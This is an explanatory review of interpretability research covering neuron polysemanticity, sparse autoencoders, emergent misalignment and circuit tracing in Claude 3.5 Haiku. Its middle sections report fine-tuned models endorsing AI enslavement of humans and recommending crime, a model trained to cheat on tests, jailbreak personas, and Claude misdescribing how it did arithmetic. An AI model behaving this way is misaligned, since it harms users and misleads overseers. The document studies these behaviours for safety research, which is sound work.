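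### What a neuron writes

Most descriptions of neurons cover what makes them fire. But a neuron also affects the rest of the model by adding a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, used a method called the Jacobian lens to translate these outputs into words.

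One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes "John" a more likely next word. It fires in prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the Gospel of John. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged only by its inputs, and an automated description of those inputs did not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

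Polysemanticity originally concerned inputs, and the 1 per cent figure measures something narrower. The figure also depends on the translation into words, so it could miss an output whose second meaning has no obvious name. Shone and Dunlap (2026) avoid some of these problems with a practical comparison in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose neurons that seemed relevant to harmful text and used them as detectors. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

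### Larger models need more neurons

The 2.9 per cent result came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) reversed the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They allowed the loss to rise by 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to stay within that limit. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they have no separate experts.

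In every dense family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token rose about 20-fold.

| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
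| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even if every neuron here had a clear description, a full account of a single prediction by the largest Gemma model would involve 286,000 of them. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to understand a large model by reading its neurons. It is not direct evidence of superposition, though, because a larger model may use more concepts at each token. The fixed percentage also makes the test slightly stricter for larger models, because they usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9 per cent rise is a smaller absolute amount.

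The group also questioned the original 7.8 per cent, which leaves out the shared expert. Counting that expert's neurons as kept raises the share to about 18 per cent of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together gives 12 per cent for the same rise in loss. Both figures are still lower than the share in any Gemma 3 model, but Tigges and colleagues happened to test a model that looks unusually sparse.

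Routing may explain part of this. inneratom-ai found that expert neurons look very selective on the tokens the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, they replaced the router's groups with groups from k-means, a standard method that groups similar items, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens first. They have not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so this explanation may not apply there.

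### Thresholds, texts and the larger aim

Cammarata warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as a neuron's job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines, so whether it has one job or several depends on whether these weak activations count. When he examined smaller samples closely and counted only strong activations, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. His tools can also overcount jobs. One used only the text before a token, so it listed unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron in places where "boat" was about to come next.

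Leaving out weak activations could hide evidence of superposition. In superposition, one active feature makes others look slightly active, so some of the mixing should appear in those weak activations. Tigges and colleagues can reply that the model loses little without them. But Elhage and colleagues' toy networks also learned to filter out small amounts of interference, so this reply does not rule out superposition.

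The choice of texts affects the results too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want interpretability mainly for unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Descriptions that work on ordinary documents may fail on gibberish, on jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), or on prompts with a new pattern that the model must learn as it reads. The blogger also proposes that an explanation should help someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. The passages that produced record activations partly address the concern about unfamiliar text, but they test only single neurons, not the model's behaviour.

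Other researchers doubted that the essay changes much. MIT Technology Review collected their reactions, which *Media Monitor* (2026) and *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarise. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

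Potts responded to the essay before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements, which tested part of the hunch on one model. Hilton's criticism is harder to answer with such measurements. A researcher could know the main function of 90 per cent of a model's neurons and still understand very little of what they compute together, much as with the transistors in Jonas and Kording's chip. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

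### Observations that would separate the accounts

The disagreement could be partly about different parts of the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that well-trained transformers near their full capacity compress features in the residual stream but not in their neurons, because the stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If this is right, neurons could be fairly free of superposition even though the toy models describe the residual stream well. Evidence about neurons alone would then not refute superposition in general.

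Researchers could learn more about these neurons by training the same network many times from different random weights. If cats and car fronts share a V-shape detector, they should share neurons in many of these networks. If the sharing is arbitrary, car fronts should share neurons with different, unrelated things each time. Researchers could also follow a neuron through snapshots of training. Recursive generalization predicts that its responses spread in small steps, each related to the one before, whereas superposition allows the neuron to start responding to something unrelated without intermediate steps.

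Such experiments need a safeguard against inventive explanations. According to 雷峰网, Cammarata describes a neuron that began with rapeseed flowers, spread to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and ended with broccoli. A chain like this could link almost any two objects. As a null model, researchers could shuffle triggers among many neurons, then ask people or models to explain both the real and the shuffled sets without telling them which are which. If the explanations of the shuffled sets are just as convincing, then a convincing explanation of a real set is little evidence that it is correct.

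Pictures containing both a cat and a car would also help distinguish the two explanations. In the toy example, two features that share a dimension partly cancel when they appear together, and the network's estimates of both are wrong. A detector for a property that cats and cars share should not have this problem.

The weights offer another kind of evidence. Superposition should produce interference weights, which are connections between features that do nothing useful or even do harm. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, look for them in a one-layer transformer by scoring how much each connection affects the output and whether it helps. Their analysis assumes superposition and replaces the neurons with learned features before scoring the connections. A fairer test would run the same analysis directly on the neurons. If the neurons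 are the model's real units, few of the strong connections between them should be useless or harmful.

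## Fine-tuning on insecure code and the features behind the change in behaviour

Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little further, usually on a few thousand examples of one task. Developers use it to teach a narrow skill and expect the model to behave much as before in other areas. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

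The training set contained 6,000 requests for help with programming, each answered with code that had a vulnerability, without any comment or warning. On new requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as intended. But some of its answers to ordinary questions said that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or recommended something illegal. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment. They had GPT-4o grade the answers to eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. It judged 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers to be misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The researchers had selected the questions, so 20 per cent is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and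 close to zero for weaker models.

Control experiments ruled out several simple explanations. Models fine-tuned on secure code stayed aligned, so training on code was not enough to cause the change. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly malicious. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests, so the fine-tuning had not simply removed their safety training. The most informative control kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it, for example for teaching. These models did not become misaligned either, even though they had learned to produce the same code. Betley and colleagues concluded that the change depends on the intent the answers seem to show.

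The researchers had expected the model to learn only the coding task, and they write that the result surprised other researchers too. Forecasts recorded in advance would be better evidence of that surprise than recollections. But the change in behaviour is hard to guess from a description of the training data, which contained no opinions about humanity or advice about crime.

Later experiments showed that the training data did not have to be code. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue thousands of number sequences, and fine-tuned another copy on the numbers without the instruction. The numbers often had bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The fine-tuned copy gave misaligned answers mostly when questions were formatted like the training data. Insecure-code models, including some that had seemed unaffected, also gave more misaligned answers when they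 had to format their replies as Python code. A test that uses only ordinary questions can therefore miss the misalignment.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

These experiments showed which data caused the change, but not what had changed inside the model. Researchers at OpenAI investigated this with a sparse autoencoder. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model stores features in overlapping directions, so each list of activations is a mixture of several features. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate them.

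Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain the method. An encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list z, which has one number for each learned feature. A decoder then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x′ = Dz + c

Each column of the matrix D is a direction in the model's activations, and the matching number in z is the strength of that feature. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce

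loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared difference between the real and rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty, the sum of the numbers in z multiplied by a constant λ that the researchers choose. The list z is so long that, with no penalty, the autoencoder could copy x through it without separating out any features. Each active feature adds to the penalty, so training pushes most of the numbers in z to zero. Researchers usually fix the length of the directions, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making z smaller and the directions longer.

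Suppose x has two numbers and the decoder has three directions: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The activations x = (3, 4) equal both 3d₁ + 4d₂ and 5d₃, so either version rebuilds x perfectly. With λ = 0.1, the first has a penalty of 0.7 and the second 0.5, so training favours the single feature. If the model's activations point along d₃ whenever a text is in Arabic, d₃ becomes a feature for Arabic.

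The penalty also makes features look slightly weaker than they are. Lowering the strength of d₃ from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but takes 0.005 off the penalty. Many newer autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the K largest numbers in z. With K = 1 and an encoder that multiplies x by the same three directions, the input (3, 4) gives 3, 4 and 5. The autoencoder keeps only the 5 and rebuilds (3, 4) exactly. The input (3.2, 3.9) gives 3.2, 3.9 and 5.04, and the autoencoder rebuilds about (3.02, 4.03). The small remainder is lost, along with any weak feature it might contain.

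The directions that training produces have no names, so researchers label a feature by looking for what its strongest examples have in common, as they do with neurons. There are usually too many features to do this by hand, so they show a language model some texts with high activations and some with low ones and ask how the two groups differ. They can then check the label on other texts, as Tigges and colleagues did with their descriptions of neurons.

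According to Peng and colleagues, sparse autoencoders were first used on images. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic were among the first to apply them to a language model, a small one with a single layer, and found features for things like Arabic text. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, scaled the method to a state-of-the-art model. Anthropic used one of their features, for the Golden Gate Bridge, to make a chatbot that brought the bridge into every answer.

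### Comparing the model before and after

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on incorrect car advice suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

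The researchers trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of the base version of GPT-4o, the model before it learned to act as an assistant. The autoencoder could use 64 features per token. They trained it on ordinary text from pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, because they suspected that the representations behind the effect had formed then. The features were therefore probably in the model before fine-tuning, but the autoencoder could miss anything fine-tuning had created from scratch.

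The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features in turn and kept the ten that made it most misaligned without making more than 10 per cent of its answers incoherent. Subtracting these features' directions from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment, which suggests that the features contributed to it.

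The strongest of the ten was number 10 in the ranking. It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in web text and on jailbreaks in chat logs, especially ones that told the model to play a character without scruples. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine were related to sarcasm, for example in long passages of deliberately terrible advice. The labels are interpretations, and some of the examples fit them loosely. The strongest examples for number 10 include wartime airmen joking about firing on mansions, but also a sardonic history of Texas and a news item about awards for sexist remarks.

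They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training. When fine-tuning rewards insecure code or bad advice, one easy way to make those answers more likely is to strengthen a character who would give them. That character would also give malicious answers to other questions. This would explain why the user's request mattered in the earlier control, since a helpful assistant might well write vulnerable code if a user asked for it for a class.

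Some evidence for this explanation does not depend on the autoencoder. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train versions of the reasoning model o3-mini to give bad answers. This method scores a model's answers instead of giving it answers to imitate. The trained models also became misaligned, and their written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". Because a score contains much less information than a written answer, the researchers take this result as a sign that the misaligned behaviour was easy to reach from what the model already represented.

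A single persona is probably too simple an explanation, however. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. Different training sets activated different combinations of the ten features, and no fine-tuned model behaved exactly like a model steered with any one of them.

The toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers had picked the feature partly because it was more active in some of the same models. Models trained on mixtures of good and bad data are a better test. The feature became noticeably more active when 5 per cent of the data was bad, while measured misalignment was still zero. Misalignment appeared only when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent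 of the code was bad. The feature was also more active in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on programming tests. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but did worse than a control on separate tests of deception.

A small amount of good data reversed most of the change. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step. Afterwards, 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead lowered the rate to 0.5 per cent in the same number of steps, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code. Training on an unrelated subject seems to have suppressed the broad misalignment without fully removing the tendency to write insecure code. The ease of the reversal is consistent with the persona explanation, but also with any other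 in which the broad change is shallow.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the features that had become less active, which the first analysis had left out. Many were related to answering questions and giving practical advice. The feature whose activity fell most was normally strongest on the marker that opens an assistant's reply, and restoring its activity brought misalignment below 1 per cent in every model tested. These features seem to protect against misalignment, but suppressing them in the original model often did little to make it misaligned.

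### A shared direction in small open models

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reached a similar result in 2025 without a sparse autoencoder. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner's group first looked for the simplest setting in which emergent misalignment occurs. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, and found emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. A model with 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while 99 per cent of its answers stayed coherent.

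The experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The rank limits how many independent directions the addition can change the output in. A rank-1 addition to a single weight matrix can only add one fixed direction to that matrix's output, in amounts that depend on the input. Even this was enough to cause emergent misalignment. This result would be hard to explain if broad misalignment required separate changes to the model's views on crime, medicine and the future of humanity.

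Researchers found a direction for misalignment by averaging a fine-tuned model's activations over its misaligned answers and subtracting the average over its aligned answers. Adding this direction to an aligned model's activations made the model misaligned. Removing the same direction from many different misaligned models made them more aligned, so these models shared at least part of the mechanism.

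This supports the claim that a few directions control the behaviour. It is weaker evidence about personas, because a difference between two averages doesn't show what the direction represents. It could be a malicious character, harmfulness in general, or a mixture of features that tend to occur together. The researchers also found separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment. Like the features in GPT-4o, these suggest that there is more than one component.

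### Later tests of the persona explanation

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison in four open models. Fine-tuning again strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering with single features made aligned models misaligned up to 62 per cent of the time and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. The persona features are therefore not specific to OpenAI's model or its autoencoder.

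They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on more of this text did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a model wrote from the same material did. Wang and colleagues had seen something similar when they fine-tuned on flawed answers and code written by people. The toxic persona feature stayed fairly inactive, and the misaligned answers appeared mainly when the model had also become incoherent. Villainous content may therefore matter less than having the assistant itself give the villainous answer, though model-written text could also differ from human text in other ways.

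The method of fine-tuning also matters. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 64. Broad misalignment was highest at rank 1 and fell almost to zero at rank 64. Activation of the persona direction fell with it, which supports the link between the persona and the behaviour. One possible reason for the effect of rank is that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn the details of insecure code, so a general change of character is the easiest way to lower the loss. But misalignment in the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions stayed at or below about 2 per cent at every rank, and the experiment used only one learning rate and one random seed, so the result should not be taken as a general law about rank.

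Suppressing the persona during training can increase misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers fine-tuned all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the persona direction. Misalignment rose from about 24 to 51 per cent, whereas steering by the same amount in a random direction lowered it. The proposed explanation is that training compensated for the steering by strengthening the persona. Removing the model's activation along the persona direction, instead of pushing it far below zero, did reduce misalignment. This result also comes from one seed per condition, but it shows that steering against a direction during training can be unsafe even when that direction can be used to control a finished model.

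*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct, in addition to shifting it from one character to another. To test this, the researchers asked models from four families, before and after fine-tuning, to answer a morality questionnaire in the role of many different people. If fine-tuning only shifted the character, the default assistant should change but the other roles should stay about as distinct as before.

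### Simple methods do better on known concepts

While OpenAI's team was finding sparse autoencoders useful, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in a 2025 Alignment Forum post that they would give autoencoder research a lower priority. They reasoned that if autoencoders find the concepts a model really uses, those concepts should help with some practical task. For the task, they chose detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, and they tested the detectors on new datasets and on jailbreaks not in the training data.

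An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on the new data. The best single autoencoder feature did worse, and combinations of several features were nearly perfect on familiar data but less reliable on new data. The researchers had expected the linear probe to pick up accidental patterns in the training data, and a probe restricted to a few features to avoid them. Probes trained on activations rebuilt by the autoencoder also did worse on new data than probes trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder was discarding some of the relevant information.

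*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma models. The table shows some of the average scores. The detection score is the chance that a text containing the concept ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines how well an answer includes the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads as fluent English.

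| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Much of the problem with detection came from the features' labels. When Wu and colleagues chose features using labelled examples instead, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words scored 0.914, so even well-chosen features had little practical advantage. Choosing better features for detection also did not improve steering.

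Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the comparison was unfair to autoencoders. They labelled features using the tags on posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. A feature active mostly in posts tagged "baseball", for instance, got that label. Steering with these features scored close to LoRA on the same benchmark, though still below prompting. However, they first filtered for features likely to steer well, then kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, whereas AxBench required a feature for every concept on its list. The result therefore shows that some autoencoder features steer well, but not that there is a good one for any concept a user might want.

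### Searching for concepts nobody has named

Peng and colleagues accept most of the negative results but argue that they come from the wrong kind of task. In AxBench and the harmful-intent study, the researchers already knew the concept and needed a way to detect it or make the model express it. Anyone who can name a concept can collect examples of it or write a prompt about it. An autoencoder should be more useful when the researcher wants to know which concept matters and has no list of candidates.

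Their main example is a study of news headlines, in which some of the same researchers looked for concepts that predict how many readers a headline attracts. They trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting, and human raters found them more helpful. An unreliable feature does less harm here than in detection, because once researchers have a description, they can check the headlines for the concept directly, without the autoencoder.

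Emergent misalignment is a fairly good example of this kind of discovery. Using the autoencoder, Wang and colleagues arrived at specific hypotheses to test, without having listed sarcasm or toxic characters in advance. They say it helped them make progress faster than simpler methods. But they already knew how the model misbehaved and had prompts that revealed it. To test whether they needed those prompts, they ranked the features again using only the models' activity on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, so a researcher reading those 100 labels might have suspected a problem before seeing a malicious answer. However, the researchers knew by then which features were important, and the result would be more convincing if someone who did not know had picked them out.

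Simple methods can also discover things. Smith and colleagues had used their autoencoder to find a mistake in their data that nobody had been looking for. A feature for question marks separated the harmless prompts from the harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on finding accidental patterns without an autoencoder. Smith and colleagues explain that one can run an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and read the passages where it responds most strongly. Doing this with the misalignment direction that Turner, Soligo and colleagues found might well turn up the same villains and sarcastic advice. The phrase "bad boy persona" had also appeared in plain English in the reasoning models' output. So it isn't clear that researchers needed an autoencoder to arrive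 at the persona hypothesis.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who replied to the DeepMind post, thought the probe experiments were a poor test of autoencoders. Even a perfect list of a model's features might not beat an ordinary probe, because the probe can use any useful combination of activations. Marks also disagreed that most of interpretability's value lies in finding unexpected problems, and put that share at only about 35 per cent. Marks thought a more important use was removing an unwanted influence on a model when no labelled examples isolate it. Autoencoders could then be useful for known concepts where the usual simple methods are not available.

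The 2026 evidence on discovery is mixed. Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four more models, which is encouraging. But in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading types of autoencoder on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Real activations may be easier or harder to separate into features than this artificial data, but good reconstruction is not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the right features.

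Features that an autoencoder fails to learn are a more serious problem for discovery than an occasional wrong label. Researchers can test a feature that the autoencoder finds, as Wang and colleagues did by steering, and reject it if it fails, but they can't do this for a feature it never learned. If a company used an autoencoder to compare a model before and after training and found no sign of a malicious persona, the autoencoder might have missed it.

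## How Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses rhymes

A sparse autoencoder can show which features are active in a text, but not how the model computes one feature from others. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method for tracing these computations and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model the company had released in October 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) includes a study of how the model writes the second line of a rhyming couplet.

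A language model, which outputs one token at a time, could improvise a rhyme by writing most of the line without regard to the ending and then picking a word that rhymes, or it could plan by choosing the rhyming word first and writing a line that leads to it. If the model plans, it should represent the rhyming word before it starts the line, and changing that representation should change the words in the middle of the line as well as the last one.

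Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the researchers "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead". They expected to find two separate paths that met at the last word, one to make sure the word rhymed and the other to make sure it made sense.

### From a network to a graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A transcoder uses the same kind of features as a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates a step of the computation instead of rebuilding activations. Researchers train it to take what a layer's neurons read from the residual stream and produce the combined output that the neurons write back. The connections between a transcoder's features can therefore suggest how one feature leads to another.

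Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. For layer i,

aᵢ = JumpReLU(Eᵢxᵢ)

yᵢ′ = D₁ᵢa₁ + D₂ᵢa₂ + … + Dᵢᵢaᵢ

Here xᵢ is the residual stream, aᵢ lists the activations of the layer's features, and yᵢ′ approximates the output of the layer's neurons. The matrix Dⱼᵢ maps the activations of layer j's features to their contribution at layer i. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. As with a sparse autoencoder, training balances error against a penalty for active features, but here the error is summed over all layers.

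Writing to many layers keeps the explanations short. If the original model strengthens the concept "Copenhagen" over seven layers, the transcoder can represent this with features in the first layer alone. But the transcoder may hide something the original does in those seven layers. In one example, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, and the cross-layer version did not.

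The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 22 per cent, so substituting it for the neurons would often change the model's output. The researchers therefore built a local replacement model for one prompt at a time. At each layer, they added an error term equal to the difference between the neurons' output and the transcoder's. They also kept the amount each attention head attends to each token, and the factors that rescale the residual stream, at their values from the original model's run. The replacement then gave exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

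With those values fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. The direct effect of a feature s on a later feature t is a single number,

effect of s on t = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the total weight of the paths from s to t that do not pass through another feature. The effects on t add up to its input before the threshold. Suppose a feature for "rabbit" receives 3 from a rhyme feature, 1.5 from a feature for carrots and −0.5 from everything else. Its input is 4, and most of it comes from the rhyme.

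An attribution graph contains all these effects for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the likely outputs, and its edges are the effects. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so a program prunes the graph. It ignores the signs of the edges and scales them so that each node's inputs sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If A is the table of scaled edges, one calculation gives the totals for every pair of nodes:

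A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Keeping only the most influential nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses about 20 per cent of the explanation.

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so people simplify it further by hand. The researchers label the features using example texts, then group those that play the same role on that prompt. For example, in a prompt where the model had to form an acronym, they merged three features for the word "digital" because only its first letter mattered. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed. The researchers also leave out parts they consider obvious, such as features that only indicate that a prompt is about arithmetic. Anthropic estimates that understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours.

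Careful researchers could draw different diagrams from the same graph, so Lindsey and colleagues treat each diagram as a hypothesis and test it by changing the features in the original model. They chose their labels and groups before they saw the results of these tests, which kept them from adjusting their interpretation to fit the results. They had more freedom in choosing the tests, and Ameisen and colleagues note that they usually tried an intervention at a range of layers and used the layer where it had the greatest effect.

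### The rabbit at the line break

The model was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues traced back what led the model to produce "rabbit" and found that important features were active on the newline token, before the second line had begun. Features on the word "it" activated features for rhyming with "it". These activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", which later promoted the final word.

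When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected a feature for "green", taken from a different poem, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. They also suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at each token in turn. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break.

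The words leading up to the rhyme are the best evidence that the model does not improvise it. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed this part of the line to wording that suited "habit". The expected ending therefore affected the words before it, which would not happen if the model considered the rhyme only at the end of the line.

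To see whether the effect went beyond one couplet, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." (One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "timid hare", so it is unclear how strictly they counted.)

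This result shows that the model can write towards a word that someone else has inserted, but not that it usually chooses such a word itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned. The evidence therefore supports planning in some couplets, and Anthropic's summary that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead" is too general.

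### Rough and exact addition

The same method showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses parallel paths for addition. For 36 + 59, one path gives a rough sum near 92, and another gives the exact last digit, 5. Combining them gives 95.

The exact path uses what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features, such as one that fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The model needs an intermediate step like this because a feature that reads the two numbers directly can't single out sums of 5, for example. Such a feature fires when f(a) + g(b) is above a threshold. Suppose it fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so that both f(1) + g(4) and f(2) + g(3) are above the threshold. The same four values also make up f(1) + g(3) and f(2) + g(4), so at least one of these must be above the threshold too. The feature would therefore also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

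Interventions mostly confirmed the two paths. Suppressing the features for the final 6 left the rough path almost unchanged, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given an answer ending in 2, since 6 plus 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such patterns.

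The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active in an unexpected context, a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. A volume's year is its number added to the year before the journal was founded. That year ends in 9, so volume 36 appeared in a year that ends in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

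The researchers could also check their labels for addition features by plotting each feature's activation for all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. From example texts alone, they had thought that the feature for 6 and 9 detected any sum ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues ask how much worse such mistakes must be for less orderly subjects. The labels "rabbit" and "habit" are also based on example texts, but the interventions on the couplet give them independent support.

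When asked how it had got 95, the model wrongly replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer in that same conversation and found the parallel paths again. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately. Ameisen and colleagues think the paths are largely compatible with being rough and precise versions of the clock algorithm that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed for other language models. But some features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, do not fit a description in terms of waves.

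### Counting characters along a curve

In many texts, every line has about the same width. To predict where the next line break goes, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains and whether another word will fit, even though its input is tokens rather than an image of the page. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

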